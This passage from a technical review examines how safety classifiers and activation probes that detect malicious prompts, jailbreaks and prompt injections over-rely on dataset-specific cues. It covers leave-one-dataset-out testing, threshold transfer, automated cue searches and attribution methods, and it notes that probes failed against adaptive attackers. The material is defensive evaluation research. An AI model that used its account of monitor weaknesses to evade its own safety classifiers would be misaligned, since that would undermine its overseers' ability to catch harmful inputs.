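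New examples can introduce new cues. If every harmful refusal in a repaired dataset came from the same language model, a guard could learn that model's style. Variety within each label, as in the Aegis2 data, may reduce this risk.

A penalty acts only on the named word, edit or direction, so training can shift weight to anything that accompanies it. Adding naturally occurring examples in which the cue conflicts with the label can also reduce reliance on cues the developer hasn't noticed. If two formatting marks always appear together, then whenever one conflicts with the label, the other does too. Edited copies don't have this effect if the edit changes only one of the marks. Neither method removes reliance on a cue that still agrees with the label throughout the new data.

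## How much do ordinary test scores overstate performance on new sources of data?

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a probe to detect malicious prompts. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 on prompts held back from the training datasets, but only 0.912 on datasets it had never seen. Across probes for four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The study is a single-author workshop paper from Zenity, a security company. Nobody seems to have repeated it on guard models, although some less direct evidence suggests that their ordinary test scores are also too high.

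### Test examples from the same source

A random split can't reveal a cue that runs through a whole dataset. An official test split, which a dataset's creators publish alongside the training data, usually has the same weakness. It stops developers from training on the test examples, but it comes from the same source as the training data. Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on official test splits.

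Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. For testing, Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both. In the 11 single-class datasets, which supply 61% of the prompts, the source determines the label.

A classifier could do well on this collection by recognising only which dataset each prompt came from. If it scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset, it would be right on 90% of the collection and have an AUROC of 0.97, based on the published dataset sizes and proportions. But it would have no basis for judging a prompt from a new dataset.

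Fomin trained another probe to identify the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. The safety probe may not use this information, but doing so would raise its score on an ordinary test.

### The leave-one-dataset-out test

The leave-one-dataset-out test removes that reward:

1. Collect labelled datasets from different sources and convert their labels to the same two classes.
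2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train the classifier on all the others.
4. Test it on the dataset set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other dataset.
6. Compare the results with cross-validation, which splits the pooled data at random into several parts and tests on each part in turn.

For datasets D₁ to D_K, the result for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained without Dᵢ and M is the measure of performance. Researchers already used this kind of test in other areas of machine learning, and Fomin applied it to datasets of malicious prompts.

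A single-class dataset has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 runs. Pooling compares scores from different probes, so the pooled AUROC can fall because one probe gives higher scores overall, even if each probe ranks its own test prompts well.

The harmless prompts in the test also have to come from sources left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector tested on four families of attack, each left out of training in turn. It caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from a random split of one pool, so the test has the same weakness as the one for *Reflex-Guard*.

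### Results for probes

Fomin's malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI system processes) and attempts to extract a secret password. The probe was an L2-penalised logistic regression on the model's activations at the end of the user's message.

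| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, left-out datasets | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The rounded scores in the last row differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the reported gap.)

Six of the datasets have official test splits. The next table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on those splits with its accuracy when the whole dataset is left out of training.

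| Dataset | Malicious share | Official test split | Left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

Enron is a collection of business emails, all labelled harmless. The false-positive rate on Enron is 0.8% in the official split, but a probe trained without Enron flagged 17.4% of the emails. The two columns use different samples, and Deepset's official split has only 116 prompts, so its small gap is uncertain.

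Performance on a new source was hard to predict. The Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench prompts but 42.8% of HarmBench prompts, although both sets consist of harmful requests. Reading the activations a few tokens later raised the HarmBench figure to 65.0% but lowered detection on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, from 71.4% to 29.1%. On InjecAgent, which hides attacks in the output of software tools, the Llama-3.1-8B probe detected 98.9% of attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none.

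### Datasets with both classes

Single-class datasets make source identity a perfect cue, but they account for only part of the overstatement. On five of the six mixed datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points when Fomin left the dataset out of training, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2 points. A mixed dataset can contain its own cues, for instance if one team wrote the attacks and another collected the harmless prompts. Its labels may also use a different definition of "malicious" from the other datasets, which would lower accuracy when it is left out even for a classifier that used no spurious cues.

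The sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, is 95.3% malicious. Fomin reports a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but this can't be the gap for the probe in the main results. That probe correctly classified about 74% of the prompts in the six datasets when they were held out, so its gap can't exceed about 26 points.

Leaving out a dataset also removes examples a classifier could legitimately learn from. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on these harmful requests fell by a further 26.5 points, to 44.6%. Training on either dataset had evidently helped the probe classify the other. The gap between the two kinds of test therefore measures how much performance depends on having seen the source, and spurious cues may account for only part of it.

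### Seven attempted repairs

Fomin tried seven standard methods for improving performance on new sources. The table gives the change in average accuracy on left-out datasets. All the results are for Llama-3.1-8B except the last, which is for Gemma-3-27B.

| Repair | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 points |
| Removing 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
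| Weighting examples by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 points |
| Weighting examples by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 points |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balancing malicious and harmless examples | −0.1 to 0.0 points |
| Removing 22 suspect features | +0.7 points |

None of the methods came close to closing the gap, though the search over settings was not exhaustive. The averages also hide large changes on individual datasets. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA but lowered it by 9 points on Mosscap.

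Reweighting can't break the link between source and label in a single-class dataset such as Enron, where every email is harmless whatever its weight. Adversarial training also struggles, as it usually does when a cue is closely correlated with the label.

None of the seven repairs changed the strength of the L2 penalty. Scikit-learn's C is listed as 1.0 in the methods section but as 0.1 for the main results in a footnote. A smaller C means a stronger penalty, but with about 100,000 training examples, even C = 0.1 corresponds to a τ of about 0.00005 in the penalised loss used earlier. Whether this penalty is weak depends on the scale of the activations. The study shows that a penalised probe can have a large gap, but not how the gap would change under a much stronger penalty.

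*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections. The first version had an F1 score of only 0.46 on a dataset left out of training. After adding training data, the team strengthened the L2 penalty and increased dropout without changing the data again, and F1 rose by 0.048. Licensing problems later forced them to drop several sources, and F1 fell by about 0.16. This fits the view that varied data matter more than regularisation, but the evidence is weak because the comparisons between versions relied on proxy tests and most of the team worked for the company that built the detector.

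### Directions that carry both kinds of information

The projection experiment in the table removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified a prompt's dataset. If those directions had contained only source information, the probe should have generalised better without them. Instead, average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

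Fomin also measured how much of the safety probe's weight vector lay within these 16 directions. The share was 9.2%, compared with 0.4% for random directions. The 0.4% is expected, since 16 is about 0.4% of the activations' 4,096 dimensions.

These results suggest that source information and safety information partly overlap, so removing one removes some of the other. Fomin does not treat the results as proof that the probe relies on the source. Harmfulness helps to identify a single-class dataset, so even a probe that used only core features would have some weight in the directions that identify the source. The comparison with random directions may also exaggerate the overlap, because most random directions have little variance and an L2 penalty shifts weight towards high-variance directions.

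### How stable are the probe's coefficients?

Fomin looked for individual cues using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active on an average token. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role play or garbled text.

Fomin trained a probe on these features and measured how well each coefficient survived the removal of a dataset:

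rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of feature j in the probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its coefficient in the probe trained without dataset i. A value near 1 means no single dataset is essential to the coefficient. A negative value means leaving out some dataset reverses the coefficient's sign.

Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 had an rⱼ below 0.5. Six of these were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so checking only that difference would have made them look useful. One kept only 3% of its coefficient when Fomin left out Jayavibhav. On Gemma-3-27B, 22 of the top 50 features fell below 0.5. The cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the count for Llama from 7 to 28.

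A feature can have a low rⱼ without being a spurious cue. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tool outputs, the coefficient of a feature that correctly detects them will shrink a lot when that dataset is left out. The measure can also miss a spurious cue that several datasets share, because its coefficient will stay high when one of them is left out.

When Fomin removed the 14 features, average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Other features probably carried much the same information, just as a classifier can switch to another formatting mark after a penalty suppresses the first. For this reason, Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

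Fomin also used rⱼ to adjust explanations of individual verdicts. A feature's contribution to a score is its activation zⱼ times its coefficient wⱼ, and multiplying this by rⱼ gives less weight to features that depend on one dataset. The adjustment changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, but Fomin did not ask people whether the new explanations were better.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

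Fomin's accuracy figures use a threshold of 0.5 for every dataset. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav, so some of the lost accuracy comes from a threshold that doesn't suit the new source.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem independently in *Beyond AUROC*. For each of four language models, they trained an L2-penalised probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. They set its threshold to flag 5% of a separate sample from Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions. They tested the probe on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts typed by real users, and then set a new threshold using other ToxicChat prompts. The table gives the false-positive rate on ToxicChat and the average share of attacks caught across 12 attack families.

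| Language model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The high detection rates under the Dolly threshold depended on accepting two to four times the intended number of false positives. Some other Dolly prompts were in the probe's training data, and Dolly prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts, so the threshold was too low for real traffic. The team set it using only 200 Dolly prompts, but chance variation in a sample that small would explain a false-positive rate of no more than about 9%. With a threshold set on ToxicChat for a false-positive rate of 1%, the probes caught between 18.8% and 41.6% of attacks.

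### Cues shared between datasets

The leave-one-dataset-out test can reveal a cue only if the cue stops working in the left-out dataset. If several teams generate their harmful prompts with the same language model, a classifier can learn that model's style from some of the datasets and use it on the others. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found this kind of overlap in question answering, where the training and test datasets shared many of the cues. The test datasets also differed greatly in how well they exposed a model's reliance on those cues.

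An automated comparison also found overlap in Fomin's collection, classing 10.5% of it as exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. A left-out harmless dataset is therefore not always completely new to the classifier, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. But the results can be too pessimistic if the left-out datasets are more unusual than the traffic a classifier will handle in use. Fomin recommends choosing datasets with different kinds of attack and different formatting.

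None of the datasets contains attacks written to defeat the probe being tested, so a small gap between ordinary test scores and scores on new sources is not evidence that the probe would withstand an attacker who could study its classifications and adapt.

### Evidence from guard models

The test requires training a new classifier for every dataset. Fomin's probes took minutes each, but fine-tuning a guard model 17 times would take much more compute. This may be why no published study seems to have done it, although related uses have begun to appear. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, routinely run the test on their company's attack detector. The detector did far worse than average on one left-out dataset, which had an unusual role-playing structure. *CorrectGuard* (2026) rotates through 13 datasets, but it tests models that predict whether a guard's verdict is correct.

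The closest substitute is an experiment in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026). They fine-tuned three versions of the same guard, each on a single dataset, and tested every version on all three datasets. This is almost the reverse of leaving one dataset out of training. The table gives F1 scores for harmful prompts, averaged over three training runs.

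| Training data | Tested on Aegis2 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

On each test set, the version trained on the same source did best, by between 5.7 and 15.1 points. Comparing scores on the same test set holds constant the share of harmful examples, which affects F1. The differences may still reflect the size of each training set or its definition of harm, as well as spurious cues. A guard trained on many sources might lose less performance on a new one.

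Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports much larger drops for guards that developers had already released. Their accuracy was 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points lower on 145 newly written prompts than on prompts from public datasets. Qwen3Guard-8B dropped the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but the two sets differ in other ways. The new prompts disguise harmful requests as business or research questions, which makes them harder. They are also 93% harmful, whereas the public set includes about 500 ordinary harmless conversations. A guard that rarely flags anything would score lower on the new prompts for that reason alone. ShieldGemma-9B, for example, was right on 95.9% of all the harmless prompts but only 32.2% of the harmful ones.

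## How can a cue that nobody suspected be found before deployment?

A developer can search for unknown cues in four steps. The developer first lists features that might predict the label, then checks on real data whether the classifier makes more errors when one of these features suggests the wrong label. The third step is to edit the feature into or out of individual texts and see whether the verdict changes. The fourth is to look for cues that the list left out. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated most of the first three steps in *UNMASK* for text classifiers, including a toxicity filter. The last step is the hardest because each method can find only the kinds of cue it can represent.

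### Proposing candidate cues

Ranking single words by how closely they follow the label, as Tasawong and colleagues did, is an easy first step, but it can't find cues such as the length of a prompt or the number of bullet points in an answer. Developers may find other possible cues in records of how people built the dataset, such as which language model wrote the harmful examples.

In UNMASK, GPT-4o reads training texts in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch as candidate cues. For each pattern, it writes a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the pattern's description, and GPT-4o corrects any mistakes. Since each pattern is code, every later step uses the same definition.

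GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns for 5,000 examples from MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then used 70% of the examples to test whether each pattern was associated with one of the three labels, and repeated the test on the other 30%. With 516 combinations of pattern and label, about 26 would pass at the 5% level by chance even if none had a real association, so the procedure adjusts for the number of tests.

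A pattern also needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present as when it is absent. The procedure then groups patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran this search on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferences between chatbot answers. In its safety section, apologetic words such as "sorry" had an odds ratio of 25.5 for the preferred answer. This resembles the refusal cue in guard models. However, this part of the study involved no model, so it shows only that the cue is in the data.

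### Screening candidates on real data

The next step looks at examples whose correct label contradicts the pattern. If a classifier relies on the pattern, it should wrongly predict the associated label more often when the pattern is present. UNMASK compares the two error rates with a two-proportion test:

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

Here p₁ is the error rate among the n₁ examples with the pattern, p₀ is the rate among the n₀ examples without it, and p is the rate in both sets combined. A pattern passes if z is above 2.33, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

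Suppose a developer suspects that a guard model treats numbered lists as a sign of harm. The following counts are invented. They show how many harmless prompts the guard wrongly flagged:

| Harmless prompts | About chemistry | Other topics | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a numbered list | 28 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 30 of 200 (15.0%) |
| Without a numbered list | 56 of 200 | 36 of 1,800 | 92 of 2,000 (4.6%) |

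The combined error rate is 122/2,200, or 5.5%, so the test gives

z = (0.150 − 0.046) / √( 0.055 × 0.945 × (1/200 + 1/2,000) ) ≈ 6.1

The guard flags prompts with lists more often because half of them happen to be about chemistry. It flags 28% of chemistry prompts and 2% of other prompts, with or without a list. Chance would produce a difference this large between prompts with and without lists less than once in a billion samples, even though the lists don't cause it. The screen can therefore pick out a feature that merely accompanies the real cue.

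The screen can also miss a cue when conflict examples are scarce. If the sample had only ten prompts with lists, two false alarms would be an error rate of 20% but would narrowly fail the test. WildGuardMix has no conflict examples for missed harm caused by refusal phrases, so a developer couldn't use it to screen for that error. UNMASK also runs the screen on training data, where a large model may have memorised the conflict examples. Held-out examples avoid this problem.

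In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, all ten patterns passed the screen on both tasks and for both models, BERT and the similar but more extensively trained RoBERTa.

### Confirming a cue by editing texts

To find out whether a pattern itself affects the verdict, UNMASK has GPT-4o remove it from a text with as few other changes as possible. The code for the pattern confirms that it is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the edited text without seeing the original label, and GPT-4o tries again if the label has changed. For each accepted edit, the effect is

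Δp = p(associated label | edited text) − p(associated label | original text)

A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant at the 1% level. The next table lists five of the ten MNLI patterns.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δp | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
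|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Second follows from first | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
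| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same in all three training runs of each model. The patterns that passed include word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it, because the average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the patterns that passed, and the test had only 27 distinct pairs of texts, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test of this size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect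 as large as the one observed.

The second task was toxicity classification on CivilComments. Six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, and together they covered six of the benchmark's eight identity groups, although the search had no access to the identity labels. The other patterns included frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". All ten passed for both models, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 points.

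Insults had the largest effect, but an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. The editing test shows only that a classifier uses a feature, so a person still has to decide whether the feature is spurious. The individual effects are exaggerated, because GPT-4o removed several patterns at once when a comment contained more than one. When it removed them one at a time, nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT.

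A similar problem affects the results on film reviews. None of the 13 word patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test there passed, and the average change was below one point. These patterns contained words such as "terrible", which express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. If an edit removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative, other words still convey that opinion, so a pattern may fail the test because the classifier has other evidence for the same verdict. The small changes suggest that rewriting by GPT-4o doesn't shift scores much by itself, at least on this task.

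The patterns can also replace human group labels when repairing a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to balance the groups for last-layer retraining on CivilComments, which raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with human group labels. Using the ten highest-ranked single words instead of the patterns gave 64.8%. Those words were all insults, so they revealed none of the identity cues.

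The advantage reversed with a repair method that trains the classifier alongside a simple model of the cues. Single words reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for the patterns from UNMASK. The patterns made that classifier more accurate on harmless comments about every identity group but less accurate on toxic ones. For a safety classifier, this would mean fewer false alarms but more missed abuse.

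### Designing a minimal-edit test

A minimal-edit test can add a cue as well as remove one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure reliance by adding the cue to inputs that the model doesn't already assign to the cue's label:

reliance = P( model predicts label j after the cue is added | model did not predict j before )

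In the image experiments, a model counted as reliant on a cue if this score was above 0.85, and as not reliant if the score was below 0.1 for every cue tested.

The substance of the text has to stay the same when a developer tests a cue. To test a refusal phrase, for example, the developer adds it to a harmful answer and leaves the dangerous information untouched. The test also needs control sentences that carry no cue, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment, because any insertion may disturb a classifier. The controls should match the cue in length and tone.

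Testing one phrase in one position can miss a cue, because a guard may respond to "I can't help with that" at the start of an answer but not at the end. The developer should therefore vary the wording and position. If a response counts as a failure when any of three phrases changes the verdict, the control condition needs three phrases too, because trying more phrases produces more changes by chance.

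Changes in both directions matter. In this invented example, a developer adds a sentence to each of 500 responses:

| Added sentence | Changed from harmful to harmless | Changed from harmless to harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | 5 |
| Control | 12 | 10 |

The control sentence changes 22 verdicts, split almost equally between the two directions, so the guard is somewhat unstable. The refusal changes 45, of which 40 move towards harmless and 5 towards harmful. If changes were equally likely in both directions, the difference of 35 would be (40 − 5)/√45 ≈ 5.2 standard errors from zero, compared with 0.4 for the control.

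The developer should edit both harmful and harmless texts. Adding a refusal to a harmful answer can reveal missed harm, and removing one from a harmless answer can reveal a false alarm. It also helps to record scores, because an edit that lowers a score from 0.99 to 0.55 changes no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 but leaves the classifier much closer to an error.

### Edits that change the correct label

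As with counterfactual pairing, an edit can change the correct label. Removing "never" from "Never mix bleach with ammonia" turns a safety warning into dangerous advice. The classifier should then change its verdict, and counting that change as a failure would overstate its reliance on the cue.

People can catch such cases by labelling both versions without knowing which is the original. The developer can then drop pairs whose labels differ, or keep them for a separate test of whether the classifier notices a change in meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava had one reviewer check 100 edits that their automated judge had accepted, and the correct label was unchanged in 94. Most of the six doubtful edits softened a statement, for example by replacing "never" with "rarely". If 6% of edits change the correct label, the classifier could be right to change its verdict on up to six of every 100 pairs, so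 finding changed verdicts on 5% of pairs would be weak evidence of a cue.

### Highlighting influential words and image regions

Attribution methods show which words influenced a score, so they might point to cues that aren't on the developer's list. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested these methods by planting cues in three text datasets, including Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The researchers inserted artificial tokens at random positions in copies of existing texts and let the tokens determine the copies' labels. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

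The classifiers learned the planted rules almost perfectly. On ordinary toxicity tests, though, their accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points on average, so ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the cue. Bastings and colleagues then compared several attribution methods:

- The gradient norm measures how sharply the score responds to small changes in a word's vector.
- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the vector itself.
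- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank text to the real one.
- LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

The table gives precision on the toxicity data, meaning the share of the highest-ranked tokens that were planted. An LSTM is an older type of neural network for text. A single-token cue determines the label by itself, and an ordered pair determines it by the order of its two tokens.

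| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero vectors | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Integrated gradients scored between 0.12 and 0.69 for BERT on this dataset, depending on its settings. These figures come from one training run per model, but they show why a developer should check an attribution method on a planted cue before trusting it. The developer also has to run the method on texts that contain the cue, and highlighted words are a poor way to show a cue such as writing style, which is spread over the whole text.

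Adebayo and colleagues studied whether explanations help when the user doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to X-rays and photographs of dogs. Heatmaps, which highlight influential parts of an image, showed the tag and stripes when these were present but were less reliable for the blur. The heatmaps also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it, which would give a developer a false alarm.

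Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps gave no clear warning on images without the cue, but their measurements are more mixed. They compared heatmaps from models that relied on the tag with heatmaps from models that didn't. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, and by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity. The heatmaps did differ, but a user could not have worked out from the differences what was wrong.

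The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. People became less confident but did not clearly reject the classifier. Among people warned about possible cues, only those using a method called TCAV gave a median rating as low as 2. TCAV tests concepts the user supplies, so someone has to think of the cue first.

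Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 image models that relied on the cue and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier to identify which kind of model a single explanation came from. On a dataset of simple shapes, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time for explanations from 60 models it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

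The result supports Cardozo and colleagues' claim about information, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding an unknown cue. They trained the detecting classifier on models with the same planted cue as the test models. A developer who could create such training models would already know the cue.

Another approach, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), groups many heatmaps by similarity so a person can look for groups where the model seems to follow an odd rule. Delzer and Bender found that it worked poorly with complex features and very small conflict groups, which is when a developer would most need it.

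### Why a feature's presence does not prove its use

Researchers can also look for cues in a language model's activations, as Fomin did by training a probe to identify each prompt's dataset. But activations contain information about many things, and a safety classifier may ignore most of it.

The developer can calculate how much a linear probe uses a cue as w·v, where w is the probe's weight vector and v is the cue's direction. If w·v is zero, the probe ignores the cue, however clearly the activations represent it. A guard model has many layers, so the developer has to remove the direction from its activations and check whether the verdict changes.

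Removing a direction from a model's activations can have a different effect from the one a probe suggests. In one informal experiment on Gemma 2, a direction in the activations predicted the model's refusals with an AUROC of at least 0.91. Removing that direction should have lowered the refusal rate, but the rate rose by 3 points. The researcher then removed the largest source of variation within each class and estimated the direction again. Removing the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. The first direction probably reflected something that accompanied refusals, such as the style of the prompts.

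### Which of two features does a classifier learn?

When two features always agree in training, nothing in the labels shows which one the classifier has learned. A developer can find out by creating examples of the missing combinations and testing the classifier on them. If all the code in a dataset is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, the missing combinations are English code and Spanish prose.

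In an informal set of experiments, a researcher paired 37 features of text, including language, formality, lying and harmful advice, in 663 ways. The researcher trained classifiers on passages in which the two features in a pair always agreed, then tested them on passages in which the features disagreed. In most of the experiments, the researcher either fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, or trained a probe on its activations.

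A single number for each feature, called its strength, predicted most of the outcomes. If D is the average log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B when they disagree, then

D ≈ s_A − s_B

where s_A and s_B are the two strengths. For pairs left out when estimating the strengths, this formula predicted the winning feature 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for probes.

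Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features, while language and unusual spelling were among the strongest. A classifier trained to detect lies could therefore easily learn a difference in style instead. In a larger model with 27 billion weights, fine-tuning relied more on harmfulness, but the improvement was smaller for the other safety features.

The result for probes follows from the preference for large features. Suppose feature A shifts the activations by +d_A or −d_A and feature B shifts them by +d_B or −d_B. If they always agree in training, a strongly penalised probe has weights roughly proportional to d_A + d_B. When A is positive and B is negative, its score is proportional to

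(d_A + d_B)·(d_A − d_B) = ‖d_A‖² − ‖d_B‖²

The feature that moves the activations further wins. In the two-feature example, the difference is 1 − 25, so the cue wins.

Fine-tuned models often relied on different features from probes. The two rankings of feature strength had a correlation of 0.63, and the margins for individual pairs had a correlation of 0.52. Fine-tuned models responded strongly to some short inserted strings that barely changed the average activations. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely on it more but had little effect on a probe. Testing a probe for cues is therefore a poor substitute for testing a guard model trained on the same data.

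Results can also change between training runs. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned. About 40% of the fine-tuned models gave the same answer to almost every text. A developer should test the exact model that will be deployed.

Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the intended feature, corrected the verdict on the other in 69% of pairs. Most failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

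These experiments used synthetic passages and perfect correlations, conditions more extreme than those in most real datasets. An AI system carried out much of the work, and the researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall account is correct at about 80%. The broad ranking still held up in other models. For probes, the rankings in four other language models correlated with the original at 0.98 to 0.99.

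### Looking for cues the search missed

A classifier can pass every test on the list and still rely on a cue that none of them covers, as the "Did you lie?" probe did on Gemma 4. Leaving a whole dataset out of training can reveal this problem even if nobody has identified the cue. If the classifier still performs poorly on new sources after the developer has dealt with the known cues, its most confident errors on those sources are a good place to look for other candidate cues.

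The search also has known gaps. UNMASK did not find the male and female identity groups in CivilComments, and its patterns cannot express topic, tone or other features that are hard to write as a line of code. Running the search again with a different language model may produce new candidates, but two models trained on similar text may miss the same cues.

Planting artificial cues gives a rough measure of how much a search misses. A colleague could add 20 cues of different kinds to copies of the training data without telling the people who run the search. If they find 14, the search misses about 30% of cues like these. The estimate covers only the kinds of cue that the colleague thought to plant. Checking whether the planted cues appear on the list of candidates requires no retraining, but testing the later steps requires a classifier trained on the altered data.

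## What can be claimed about a classifier after these tests?

A developer can claim that a safety classifier is accurate on data like its test set, that it is accurate on data from new sources, or that it resists attackers who study it and adapt. Each claim needs its own evidence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a probe that caught 90% of short attack prompts but only 12% of attacks placed inside very long prompts. Better designs fixed most of that problem but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted.

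### Three claims and their evidence

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
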